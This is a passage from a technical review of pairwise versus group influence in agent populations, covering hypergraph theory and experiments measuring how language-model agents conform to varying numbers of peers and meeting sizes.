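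Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, turn this objection into a theorem. They ask how many variables must act jointly in at least one term when an analyst splits an agent's update rule into a sum, and prove that the answer is the same in every exact representation. Their proof is for deterministic rules, and Cozzo gives a counterpart for agents that pick groups at random. For k and l in the four-agent example, the joint term is

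P(both disagree) − P(only k disagrees) − P(only l disagrees) + P(neither disagrees)

where P is i's probability of switching and j agrees with i throughout. Under the linear rule this is 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/6 + 0 = 0. Under the squared rule it is 2/3 − 5/12 − 1/12 + 0 = 1/6. Rewriting the squared rule as weighted copying leaves the 1/6 unchanged, because the switching probabilities are the same.

Much of the dispute is therefore about words. *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics* (2026) argues that both positions can hold, because networks with unrestricted rules can reproduce the behaviour, while hypergraphs explicitly record who interacts with whom. Under the definition used here, the squared rule is a group interaction in either notation, because the joint effect of k and l differs from the sum of their separate effects.

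### What data on pairs can predict

One-on-one tests can be useless for predicting what a population does under a nonlinear rule. When an agent meets a single peer, every rule with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 makes it copy that peer. Even thousands of these tests wouldn't reveal whether the agents follow a linear, squared or threshold rule.

The rules have different consequences in larger meetings. Let x be the share of a large population that approves some practice, and suppose that agents meet in random groups of three. Under the linear rule, x has no tendency to rise or fall. Under the squared rule, the equations of Llabrés and colleagues give

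dx/dt = ½ x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

If 60% approve, approval initially grows by 2.4 percentage points per round, where a round gives each agent one update on average. It then keeps rising towards 100%, while in a population that starts at 40% it falls towards zero. From the pair data, the tester would predict no drift in either case.

Watching agents in their real meetings and recording the effect of each peer separately is better, but it can still fail. Cozzo compares two schedules for six agents:

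- Schedule A has the meetings {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4,6} and {3,5,6}.
- Schedule B has the meetings {1,2,4}, {1,3,5}, {2,3,6} and {4,5,6}.

Under both schedules, each agent attends two meetings, the same twelve pairs meet once and the same three pairs never meet. If agents follow the squared rule and only agent 2 or only agent 3 disagrees with agent 1, agent 1 switches with probability 1/8 under either schedule. If both disagree, the probability is 1/2 under schedule A, where they meet agent 1 together, and 1/4 under schedule B, where they meet it separately. Because all the pair data are the same for both schedules, no method of analysing them could predict both results. With the linear rule, the probability when both disagree is 1/2 under either schedule.

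State-dependent weights do not solve this problem. To calculate them, an assessor must know f at every fraction that can occur. For a meeting of five in which the theorem's conditions hold, this means measuring f at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With those three values and a list of the meetings, the assessor can predict what the agents will do without converting anything into pairs. The conversion may still help with mathematical analysis, since theorists have better tools for networks than for hypergraphs.

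Cozzo also shows how much information about groups a given rule requires. For a linear rule, the assessor only needs to know how often an agent meets each peer, with each meeting weighted by its size. For a squared rule, the assessor also needs to know how often each pair of peers meets the agent together, but nothing about larger combinations, even if meetings have twenty members. A threshold rule generally requires the full record of who met whom. A smooth, gently curved response function therefore requires much less of this information than a sharp threshold.

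Pair data are most useful when influence is linear. In simulations with up to 12,000 agents on random hypergraphs, Llabrés and colleagues found that the linear group rule produced the same large-scale behaviour as an ordinary voter model on the projected network, where all of an agent's links have equal weight. An assessor interested only in how long disagreement lasts could then ignore the groups.

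Fixed weights still apply only to the schedule that produced them. If an operator dissolves the group {i,k,l} in the four-agent example, i has two groups left, and its weights on j, k and l change from 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The influence of j on i rises by half, although neither j nor its meetings with i have changed. Rommens and colleagues observe of a similar case that someone who has only the weighted network cannot predict what happens when a group forms or dissolves.

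Sometimes an approximation is good enough even for nonlinear rules. Llabrés and colleagues compared the squared rule in groups with a squared rule that each agent applied to all its neighbours on the projected network. In well-connected populations, both versions had nearly the same amount of disagreement at the plateau before consensus, but they took different times to reach consensus. For groups of three in a large, densely connected population, their equations imply that the group version moves towards consensus at half the speed of the network version. The network version discards the information about which agents met together, but its neighbours still act jointly, so its success does not show that separate pair influences are enough.

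### Why a sudden jump proves little

Group influence can create a tipping point, at which a behaviour suddenly takes over a population. Peixoto and colleagues argue that threshold rules on ordinary networks produce the same jumps, and that an assessor therefore cannot infer from a jump alone that agents influence each other in groups.

For example, suppose that the agents in a large population never hold meetings. In each round, every agent reads private messages from four randomly chosen others and uses a shortcut in the next round only if at least two of the four are using it now. If r is the share using the shortcut, the share in the next round is the probability that two or more of the four are users:

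6r² − 8r³ + 3r⁴

This equals r when r is 0, about 0.23 or 1. A shortcut that starts with 20% of the agents dies out, while one that starts with 25% spreads to everyone. The population therefore has a critical mass of about 23%, even though every message has one sender and one recipient.

Researchers disagree about what to call such a rule. Neuhäuser and colleagues treat threshold models on networks as accumulated two-way influences, because the agent only adds up its neighbours' states. Peixoto and colleagues say that such a rule is not pairwise, since no single neighbour determines the result. Rommens and colleagues describe it as pairwise in structure and joint in mechanism. The last description is the most useful to an assessor. The jump in the example comes from a group interaction in the sense used here, but the meeting schedule does not cause it.

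A jump does not prove joint influence either. Rommens and colleagues point to the Kuramoto model, in which each of many oscillators, such as flashing lights, adjusts its rhythm to its neighbours'. Each oscillator's total adjustment is a sum of pairwise effects, yet the population can synchronise abruptly. Among AI agents, an update to a shared model or prompt could also change every agent's behaviour at once without any influence between them.

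Smooth records can be just as ambiguous. Rommens and colleagues compare a single group of four agents with four overlapping groups of three. Both systems have the same projected network. At each step, an agent is active exactly when all the other members of at least one of its groups were active in the previous step. If one agent starts active, the activity dies out at once in both systems, and if all four start active, it never stops in either. If exactly two start active, the systems differ after one step. In the single group, all activity stops because each agent needs three active peers. In the groups of three, the two inactive agents each have two active peers and become active. An assessor who can set the starting states will learn more from one such run than from a long log in which exactly two agents are never active at once.

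## Measuring how an AI agent responds to several peers

Starting states are easiest to set when the peers exist only as text in a prompt, and the assessor then needs only one agent. The assessor tells the agent what its peers have done, changes only that information between queries, and counts how often the agent adopts a behaviour, whether a belief, a working practice or a way of cheating. The result is the agent's response function, which Baumann and Starnini write as f(m,k), where k is the number of peers the agent sees and m is the number of those who have adopted the behaviour.

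### Querying one agent

1. Fix the prompt. It should match what the agent will receive in use, including its role, its task and the form in which it learns about its peers. It also has to settle what the other k − m peers are doing. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, they "have not weighed in", which probably puts less pressure on the agent than open disagreement would.
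2. List the values of k that occur in the real system, and for each one let m run from 0 to k. The case m = 0 shows how often the agent adopts the behaviour without any encouragement.
3. Shuffle everything that should not matter, such as the peers' names, their order and the order of the answer options.
4. Query the model n times for each combination of m and k, always in a fresh session, and record the fraction of adoptions. The standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), which is at most 0.035 for 200 queries. If the model's weights are open, the assessor can read the probabilities of the answer words directly instead.
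5. Decide in advance how to count refusals. Baumann and Starnini repeated the query when the model declined to take a position, and after five such answers in a row they chose yes or no at random.

For a team in which every agent sees five peers, this means six values of m, or 1,200 queries at 200 each.

The assessor has to measure the agent both with no peers and with one peer, because an agent's certainty when alone does not reliably predict how it reacts to a peer. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven open models classify each short text ten times, then showed them a dissenting peer's answer and explanation. Judging alone whether texts were sarcastic, Gemma 27B gave the same label all ten times for 99.95% of them. One dissenting peer still shifted its answers by an average of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 7 to 15% of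 exchanges, depending on the task, the listening model moved away from the peer's answer, so f(1,k) can be lower than f(0,k). The size of the shift depended more on the listening model than on the speaking one, which is a reason to begin with one curve per listener and treat the peers as interchangeable.

### What the shape of the curve implies

When k is fixed and m grows, even independent peers produce a concave curve, in which each additional adopter adds less than the one before. If each adopter has a 5% chance of persuading the agent, one to four adopters give 5%, 9.75%, 14.3% and 18.5%. A concave curve alone therefore does not show that peers weaken one another's influence. Plotting −ln(1 − f) against m makes departures from independence easier to see, because independent influences give a straight line. A downward bend means that later adopters partly duplicate earlier ones, and an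 upward bend means that they reinforce one another.

In a linear curve, each additional adopter among the peers raises the agent's probability of adopting by the same amount. Agents that copy one randomly chosen peer have a linear curve, and one-peer tests are enough to measure it. In an S-shaped curve, the first few adopters have little effect, the next few have a large effect, and the last few have little.

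The shape of the curve also affects whether a population can have a critical mass. Suppose agents mix at random, never adopt a belief without seeing a peer who holds it, and drop it at a constant correction rate, as in the invented team of twelve. If the curve is concave or linear, each believer converts fewer agents as believers become more common, so there is no critical mass. If the curve is S-shaped, each believer may convert more agents as others join. A critical mass then exists for some range of correction rates if f(2,k) is more than 2k/(k − 1) times f(1,k). For an agent that sees ten peers, two believers have to be at least 2.2 times as persuasive as one. In meetings of three, where each agent sees two peers, they have to be more than four times as persuasive. In the invented team they were twelve times as persuasive.

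An S-shaped curve can also come from influences that add up on another scale. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups of agents, usually 32 per group, that exchanged messages about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They fitted a rule from the physics of magnets that adds an agent's own leaning to the separate influence of each neighbour and uses the total to set the probability of each answer. The rule predicted opinions on new questions and new types of network better than standard baselines.

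In rules of this kind, the influences add up in log-odds. Suppose an agent adopts a claim 1.8% of the time when alone, which is −4 in log-odds, and each endorser adds 1.5. One to four endorsers then give 7.6%, 27%, 62% and 88%. This curve is S-shaped, and independent influences would give only 13% for two endorsers. A tester could still predict every value from the zero-peer and one-peer results by adding log-odds instead of combining probabilities. Before one-peer tests are dismissed as useless, plotting the log-odds against m can show whether they follow the straight line that this rule predicts. Some models fail this check too. In the debating experiment, one opponent had practically no effect on MiniCPM5-2B, but two did.

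### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose that an agent accepts a false claim in 5% of sessions with one endorser and 15% of sessions with two. Two independent endorsers would give 9.75%. To tell 15% from 9.75%, the assessor needs the following number of trials in each arm of the experiment:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is 0.15 and q is 0.0975. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a difference of this size. This gives about 610 trials per arm. In one arm, the agent sees both endorsers together. In the other, it sees them in two separate sessions, and the trial counts as an acceptance if it accepts the claim in either. The comparison takes about 1,840 queries in total.

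With 200 trials per arm, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 36%. Large effects need far fewer trials, and about ten per arm are enough to tell the invented team's 60% from 9.75%.

The baseline must be corrected if the agent sometimes accepts the claim without any endorser, because combining two separate sessions counts that chance twice. If the agent accepts the claim 2% of the time when alone and 5% of the time with one endorser, the correct prediction for two independent endorsers is 1 − 0.95²/0.98, or 7.9%. An assessor who didn't test the agent alone would set the baseline too high and might miss a real group effect.

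A statistically clear group effect may also be too weak to produce a critical mass. In this example, two endorsers are three times as persuasive as one, but when agents meet in threes, a critical mass requires a factor of four. Such a team would therefore have no critical mass at any constant correction rate.

### From one agent's curve to a cascade

Baumann and Starnini (November 2026) measured f(m,k) for a small open model, mistral:7b, and tested whether it predicted how a population of such agents would behave. They told the agent that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it one of four political posts (two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights), and said that m of the k peers it followed supported the post. They then asked for a yes or no on sharing it. They ran 200 queries for every m at each of 147 values of k between 1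 and 155, or about two million queries per post.

The earlier comparison of 2 sharers among 10 contacts with 20 among 100 showed that the agent did not respond to a fixed percentage of its peers. The number of sharers needed also varied with the number of contacts. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them (28–34%) had done so, while an agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18 (8–12%). The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, the agent shared the gun post with a probability of 0.82 and the others with at most 0.23.

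The researchers then placed an agent at each node of networks with 1,000 nodes and made a random fraction of them initial sharers. Every other agent decided again whenever more of its contacts had shared, and a decision to share was final. Since an agent gets a new chance at each step, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)]

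For example, if the agent shares with probability 0.1 when there is one sharer, 0.3 when there are two and 0.6 when there are three, then F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.75.

Baumann and Starnini used F in a mean-field calculation to predict cascades. They started with the probability that a contact is an initial sharer and calculated how often agents with each number of contacts would then share. They used the result to update the probability that a contact shares, and repeated these steps until the values stopped changing. They also ran the calculation with a single curve, obtained by treating each f(m,k) as a function of the share m/k and averaging over all values of k in the network. The table gives the lowest and highest tipping points among the four posts, where the tipping point is the percentage of initial sharers at which a cascade reaches half the population.

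| Network | Observed | Predicted from f(m,k) | Predicted from the average over k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, five contacts on average | 5.9–20.6% | 5.8–21.1% | 4.5–18.5% |
| A few hubs, most agents with 3–5 contacts | 5.6–14.7% | 4.4–13.3% | 1% or less |

The average over k fails because it mostly reflects the few agents with many contacts. In the network with hubs, only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but they accounted for most of the different values of k and so for 94% of the weight in the average. For the post "Migration must be limited", the averaged agent became more likely than not to share once about 20% of its contacts had, while agents with three to five contacts needed 37–46%. The calculation therefore treated nearly every agent as being as responsive as a hub, and predicted that the post would spread through the network even if very few agents shared it at first.

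Weighting each number of contacts k by how many agents have it reduced the average error in the final cascade size from 14 to 9 percentage points. No fixed correction factor would work, because the error can be positive or negative. On a sparse network with an average of two contacts per agent, the averaged curve put the probability of sharing the gun post at 0.45 when a third of an agent's contacts had shared it. The measured probability for agents with three contacts was 0.82, and the curve failed to predict a cascade that grew from 1.6% of agents to about 73%.

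Measuring one large group and applying the result to every agent did not help. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the curve for k = 155. When they read the curve by the proportion of sharers, the calculation predicted that every post would take over every network from a seed of 0.5%. When they read it by the number of sharers, the calculation predicted almost no spread beyond the seed.

If every agent has the same number of contacts, there is nothing to average over and the error is zero. Someone assessing fixed teams can therefore measure a single value of k. For a network with hubs, the size of the full grid grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

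The full curve's success is not very surprising, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k. As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, f(m,k) therefore described their decisions completely. The police post still spread slightly earlier than its curve predicted. The stronger result is that even for such simple agents, a measurement that leaves out k can get the tipping point badly wrong.

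### The majority force

Sometimes the agents choose between two equally good options, and each peer supports exactly one of them. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) studied this case with ten models. One agent at a time received a list of all the others, each with a random name and the letter of the option it supported, and replied with the option it wanted to support. Groups started evenly split and had up to ten updates per agent on average.

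Let x be the lead of the first option, meaning its supporters minus those of the second, divided by the size of the group. De Marzo and colleagues fitted the probability that an agent chooses the first option with

P(x) = ½[1 + tanh(βx)]

The number β is the majority force. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, x is 0.2, and an agent chooses that option with a probability of 50% if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3. The log-odds of choosing an option are 2βx, so each of its supporters adds the same amount. Separate influences can produce this S-shaped curve too, as long as β stays the same.

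For most models, however, β fell with group size once groups were large enough. To check whether the agents were simply miscounting, De Marzo and colleagues asked the same models which letter was more frequent in a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow a majority even in groups of 20, yet it found the more frequent letter in 80% of nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo did. The decline therefore probably comes from how the models treat many peers' opinions, not from an inability to count them.

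Two thresholds of β determine how a group behaves. If β is below 1, random choices outweigh the pull of the majority and the group stays near an even split. Above 1, any lead tends to grow until it reaches a stable level where x = tanh(βx). Complete agreement requires a higher β, because some agents still stray at random. When β is 2, for example, about 2% of agents stray at any moment, or one agent in a group of 50 and about 20 in a group of 1,000. A group of N agents reaches complete agreement within a reasonable time only if the expected number of strays is around one or less, which requires β to be at least about ½ ln N.

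As N grows, β falls and this requirement rises. The two are equal at the critical group size, beyond which the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the requirement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they studied. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Models with higher scores on general knowledge tests had larger critical sizes. The estimates for the largest groups rest on few runs, and GPT-4 Turbo had only one run at 1,000 agents.

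*Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. According to the University of Konstanz's announcement (*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, AlphaGalileo), the published version also covers ten models and puts the limit between about 30 and 1,000 agents, depending on the model. De Marzo says in the announcement that all the models followed the same law. The preprint had reported GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception.

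The critical size marks the point where unanimity becomes unlikely, but it is not a safety limit. In a group of 1,000 with a majority force (β) of 2, 98% of members follow one convention even though the group does not reach unanimity. For an assessor worried about harmful norms, β = 1 is the more important threshold. The critical size also assumes that every agent sees the whole group. If agents in a population of 1,000 each see only 20 peers, the assessor should measure β with 20 visible peers, and the formula for full agreement may no longer apply.

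### How the measurement goes wrong

Many experiments cannot show whether an agent responds to the number of adopters among its peers or to their share. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* always uses ten peers, so its S-shaped curves are consistent with both. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) also found S-shaped curves. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini already yielded to a minority. The study's prompt gives percentages, and its sample version has 75% of 10 peers disagreeing, which is not a whole number of peers. Three conditions are enough for a first check: 2 adopters among 4 peers, 2 among 10 and 5 among 10. The first two have the same number of adopters, and the first and third have the same share.

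Prompts without memory cause a different error. The formula for F treats each decision as independent, but an agent that remembers declining twice may stick to its answer. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, independent decisions give a 75% chance of sharing by the third exposure. If each agent instead had a fixed threshold, and separate sessions sampled from the range of thresholds, the chance would be 60%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert reminded the agent of its previous answer, which partly addresses the problem. A better test adds the adopters one after another within a single session and compares the result with F. If agents can abandon a behaviour, the experimenter also needs to measure a second curve for how likely they are to keep it.

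Results for one piece of content often do not apply to another, and an average can hide thresholds. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six frontier models in October 2026 by asking them to fill a blank in a sentence with a word, with 100 trials per condition. The study then added 1, 2, 5 or 10 participants who all preferred a word that the model had chosen less often. When the model had sometimes chosen this word on its own, the word's use rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten, with little change after five. When the word had a very different meaning, its use hardly rose.

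Results for single words differ sharply from this smooth average. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone, but did so in 9% of trials with one participant and 99% with two. If the two participants had influenced it independently, the latter figure would have been 17%. For another word, the increase was 5 percentage points with one participant, 64 with two and only 29 with ten. "Spectacular" is an extreme case, but an assessor who had only the average would not know that such jumps occur. Plotting each item separately and averaging only those with similar curves is safer. Because all the participants agreed in every condition, these tests also do not separate the effect of the number who agree from the effect of their share of the group.

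The wording of the options and the prompt also affects the measured response. De Marzo and colleagues found that models preferred an option called "Yes" so strongly that swapping the labels at random did not restore the usual curve, so they used the letters k and z as labels instead. Llama 3 70B produced a very different curve with two of five alternative prompts. An assessor should therefore repeat a few points with reworded prompts before trusting the exact position of a threshold.

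Token probabilities can differ from what an agent would write. The coherence study compared only the model's scores for the first pieces of the words "ADOPT" and "DECLINE", so even an agent that would have refused to answer received an adoption probability. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, can also change the result. At temperature 1, log-odds of −1 between two answers give a probability of 27%. At 0.3, the setting Baumann and Starnini used, sampling divides the log-odds by 0.3 and the probability falls to 3%. A low temperature can therefore make a gradual response curve almost as steep as a threshold. De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial change between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, perhaps because much of their variation came from the lists and not from sampling.

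The curve may also change if the agent writes out its reasoning before answering. Soffer and colleagues ran their test with seven unanimously wrong peers once with answers only and once with reasoning first. If the deployed agent reasons first, the assessor should sample complete answers at several points on the curve and check that the token probabilities agree with them.

A count of adopters is also a poor substitute for real messages, which contain arguments and may come from other models. Laustsen and colleagues found that a peer running a different model influenced GPT-OSS 20B 17–79% less than another copy of itself did, depending on the task, while Llama 70B was influenced more by other models than by its own copies. A curve measured in a team of identical agents may therefore be wrong for a team that mixes models.

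Most of the detailed curves come from small or old models. Baumann and Starnini used a model with about 7 billion parameters, the coherence study used two with 3 and 7 billion, and De Marzo and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models followed majorities more strongly, so older results could understate how much current models conform. But current models differ widely. With ten participants and a word the model sometimes used on its own, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured an average shift of 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before relying on an older curve, an assessor should at least remeasure the response to zero, one, two and all k adopters on the exact model version in use.

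## Testing meeting size while keeping pair contacts fixed

A response curve describes one agent in one meeting. Agents in use attend many meetings, and an operator can often choose between many small ones and a few large ones. Larger groups usually make each pair of agents meet more often, so comparing a population run in groups of three with the same population run in groups of six changes both the meeting size and the number of pair contacts.

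Splitting N agents into groups of g produces N(g − 1)/2 pair contacts per round. For 12 agents, that is 12 contacts in groups of three, 18 in groups of four and 30 in groups of six. If the agents conform more in groups of six than in groups of three, the cause could be either the meeting size or the number of other agents each one heard from, which rose from two to five.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) compared group sizes without keeping pair contacts fixed, using language-model agents that decided how much to contribute to a shared pool. In a population of 12, the effects of the experimental conditions did not differ detectably between groups of three, four and six. This is a reasonable check that the study's main results do not depend on group size. It does not show that meeting size is irrelevant, because the effects of size and extra contact could have cancelled each other out.

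If each agent's total number of contacts is fixed, changing the meeting size also changes how many meetings it attends. An agent has four contacts in a meeting of five and two in a meeting of three, so it reaches the same total with half as many meetings of five.

### Six members, three schedules

Gu and colleagues built their main experiment of November 2026 around a group of six members. Members 1 to 5 form a core, and member 6 joins some of the meetings. The group meets under one of three schedules:

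- **Base:** two copies of each of the ten possible trios of core members, plus five copies of each of four further trios, two of which include member 6.
- **Regroup:** the same core trios, but with the four further trios replaced by four others that contain exactly the same pairs.
- **Resize:** the same further trios as in the base schedule, but with the twenty core meetings merged into six meetings of all five core members.

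| Schedule | Core meetings | Further meetings | Meetings per core member | Meetings for member 6 | Pair contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 trios | 20 trios | 22 | 10 | 120 |
| Regroup | 20 trios | 20 other trios | 22 | 10 | 120 |
| Resize | 6 meetings of five | 20 trios | 16 | 10 | 120 |

Cozzo's two schedules for six agents, described earlier, fit these counts. The further trios can be {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4,6} and {3,5,6} in the base schedule, and {1,2,4}, {1,3,5}, {2,3,6} and {4,5,6} after regrouping. Exchanging agents 1 and 6 turns one set into the other. *Cycle switching in Steiner triple systems of order 19* (Erskine and Griggs, 2024) describes this pattern of four trios on six points as the smallest that allows such an exchange in the designs it studies, in which every pair appears in exactly one trio.

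With these trios, members 1 and 6 never meet. Member 6 meets each of members 2 to 5 five times, pairs 2–5 and 3–4 meet six times each, and the remaining eight pairs meet eleven times each. These numbers are the same under all three schedules because each change to the base schedule removes 60 contacts and puts the same 60 back in different meetings.

The 14 topics are debate motions, such as abolishing capital punishment or subsidising space exploration, from ArgKP-2021, a public collection of human-written arguments. Each topic has a pool of 15 members, all copies of the same model. Each member holds one argument for each side and presents the one that matches its initial stance. The researchers divided the pool into three cores of five, combined each core with each of the ten members outside it, and used all 64 patterns of initial stances. This gives 3 × 10 × 64 = 1,920 configurations per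 topic and model, or 161,280 for 14 topics and six small open models.

In each meeting, every member reads the arguments of the others present and says whether it supports or opposes the motion. Gu and colleagues calculated the log-odds of support from the model's scores for the two answers and converted them into a probability. They averaged each member's probabilities over its meetings, then averaged the results across the six members to get the group's support.

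Every meeting starts from the initial stances, with nothing carried over from earlier meetings. If the order of the arguments is also fixed, repeating a meeting only gives its result more weight in the average. Rebuilding the design with the trios above therefore takes only 15 distinct meetings, or 47 readings, per configuration. If the model's probabilities are not available, far more data is needed. Detecting a change of 2.6 percentage points near 50% by sampling answers takes about 5,800 answers per schedule, at the power and false-alarm rate used earlier.

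### Larger meetings favour the majority

The table shows the typical change in group support relative to the base schedule, in percentage points. These values are root mean squares, so rises and falls do not cancel. In the last column, changes towards the initial majority among the five core members are positive.

| Model | Regroup, typical change | Resize, typical change | Resize, shift towards majority |
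|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 4.38 | 5.61 | 2.85 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 2.30 | 3.09 | 0.93 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 3.87 | 6.70 | 2.27 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.39 | 5.33 | 2.74 |
| Phi4-mini | 1.39 | 3.22 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.20 | 2.23 | 0.61 |
| Average | 2.59 | 4.36 | 1.72 |

Resizing had the larger effect in all six models and in 81 of the 84 combinations of model and topic. It also had the larger effect in 35 of 36 combinations on six further topics, and in all 30 combinations when five other models debated those six topics.

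On average, larger meetings shifted support towards the majority's view, but the shift was consistent only when the majority favoured the motion. Larger meetings raised support in every model when three or four core members initially supported the motion, and lowered it in 8 of 12 cases when one or two did. Some models therefore also became more favourable to the motion in larger meetings, whatever the majority thought.

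Regrouping produced almost no shift towards the majority, at most 0.03 points in any model. The design nearly guarantees this, because swapping members 3 and 4 turns the base schedule into the regroup schedule. The study averages over all stance patterns, so every pattern under one schedule has a counterpart under the other, and only differences between the two members' arguments can make the averages differ. The result is a useful check on the calculations but provides little evidence about the models.

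Part of the resize effect may come from a change in how meetings are weighted in a member's average. Resizing cuts a core member's core meetings from 12 to 6 but leaves its 10 other meetings in place, so the share of its average that comes from those other meetings rises from 45% to 62.5%. This can change the average even if the member responds the same way to four peers as to two.

The five-agent design described at the start avoids this problem because its two schedules have no meetings in common. The typical differences in that design were 7 to 21 points, larger than in the main experiment, and they cannot come from giving different weights to the same meetings.

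### Predicting the effects from pairs

A difference between schedules with equal pair contacts does not yet prove that pairwise rules fail. Gu and colleagues tested several, all of which start from two measurements: a member's log-odds of support when alone, a, and the change v that each peer causes when it is the only one present. With n peers, the predicted log-odds are

z = a + w × (sum of the peers' separate effects v)

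The rules differ in the weight w:

- The sum rule uses w = 1, so influences add up in full.
- The mean rule uses w = 1/n, so only the average peer matters.
- The size rule uses a weight measured for each number of peers.
- The stance rule has separate weights for allies and opponents, which also depend on how many opponents are present.

The size and stance weights came from the debating experiment described at the start, which also had conditions with up to three allies. When estimating the weights, the researchers left out the topic they wanted to predict, and they did not fit any parameters to the group results.

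The sum rule greatly overestimated the effect of resizing meetings in five of the six models, because each peer had less influence in larger meetings. The measured weight per peer was between 0.50 and 0.77 with two peers and between 0.29 and 0.49 with four. For Granite4.2-3B, the weights were 0.66 and 0.40. If each peer alone would shift this model's log-odds by 2, two peers together would shift them by about 2.6 and four by 3.2, while the sum rule predicts 4 and 8. Across the models, total influence grew roughly as the number of peers raised to a power between 0.21 and 0.36. The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a law of this form for people in 1981, with a power below 1, as part of his social impact theory.

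Frontier models showed a similar flattening in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's word-choice tests, where five participants had about as much effect as ten. The majority force also declines in large groups.

However, the point at which adding peers stops having an effect differs between models. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, showed 12 open models simple images that the models judged correctly when alone, along with wrong answers from up to ten participants. The error rate levelled off at three or four participants in a few models but kept rising in most. Each added peer may still have had less influence than the last, but an assessor cannot assume that the effect stops growing at four. When a fifth of the participants gave the correct answer, conformity fell markedly in the model studied most closely. The stance rule tries to capture this kind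 of effect.

### Meeting by meeting or all at once

An analyst can apply the same rule in two ways. The meeting-wise version calculates the log-odds for each meeting, converts them into a probability and then averages the probabilities. The network version averages the log-odds over all of a member's meetings and then converts the average into a probability. When all meetings have the same size, the network version of the size rule depends only on the contact counts, so it predicts that regrouping has exactly zero effect.

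Suppose member 1 leans towards a motion, with log-odds of 1 when alone. Members 2 and 3 support the motion and members 4 and 5 oppose it. In a trio, each supporter adds 1 to member 1's log-odds and each opponent subtracts 1. Considering only the further trios:

- Under the base schedule, member 1 meets both supporters in one trio and both opponents in the other. Its log-odds are 3 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.953 and 0.269, with a mean of 0.611.
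- After regrouping, it meets one supporter and one opponent each time. Its log-odds are 1 in both trios, and the mean probability is 0.731.

The network version averages the log-odds of 3 and −1 to get 1, so it predicts 0.731 for both schedules. It misses the 12-percentage-point difference between them, although no peer in the example changes another peer's influence on the log-odds.

The table shows how well the size rule predicted the real effects. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than predicting no change, and a negative score is worse than that.

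| Model | Regroup, meeting-wise | Resize, meeting-wise | Resize, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 0.76 | 0.20 | −0.38 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Phi4-mini | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

The best result was 0.76 for LFM2.5-1.2B, where the rule explains 76% of the mean squared regroup effect and cuts the typical error from 2.3 points to about 1.1. The stance rule did better for some models, scoring 0.70 for Granite4.2-3B and 0.22 for MiniCPM5-2B on regrouping. For Phi4-mini and Qwen3.5-4B, no rule clearly beat a prediction of no change on either task.

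The meeting-wise size rule also predicted part of the shift towards the majority, on average 0.65 of the 1.72 points, while the network version predicted 0.08. The invented example suggests one reason. In trios, an agent sometimes meets only supporters and sometimes only opponents, and averaging these extremes pulls its probability towards the middle, whereas in a meeting of five it faces the same balance of opinion every time. But nearly all of this predicted shift came from Granite4.2-3B, LFM2.5-1.2B and Gemma4-E2B. For MiniCPM5-2B, the rule predicted a shift of −0.09 points, but the observed shift was 2.74.

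MiniCPM5-2B barely reacts to one opponent but reacts to two. A rule built from one-peer effects therefore has almost nothing to add up, which makes this model the best candidate in the experiment for a group interaction that persists under a change of scale. However, the failure of a few simple rules does not prove that such an interaction exists, because a better pairwise rule may explain the result.

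### The Jensen gap and its limit

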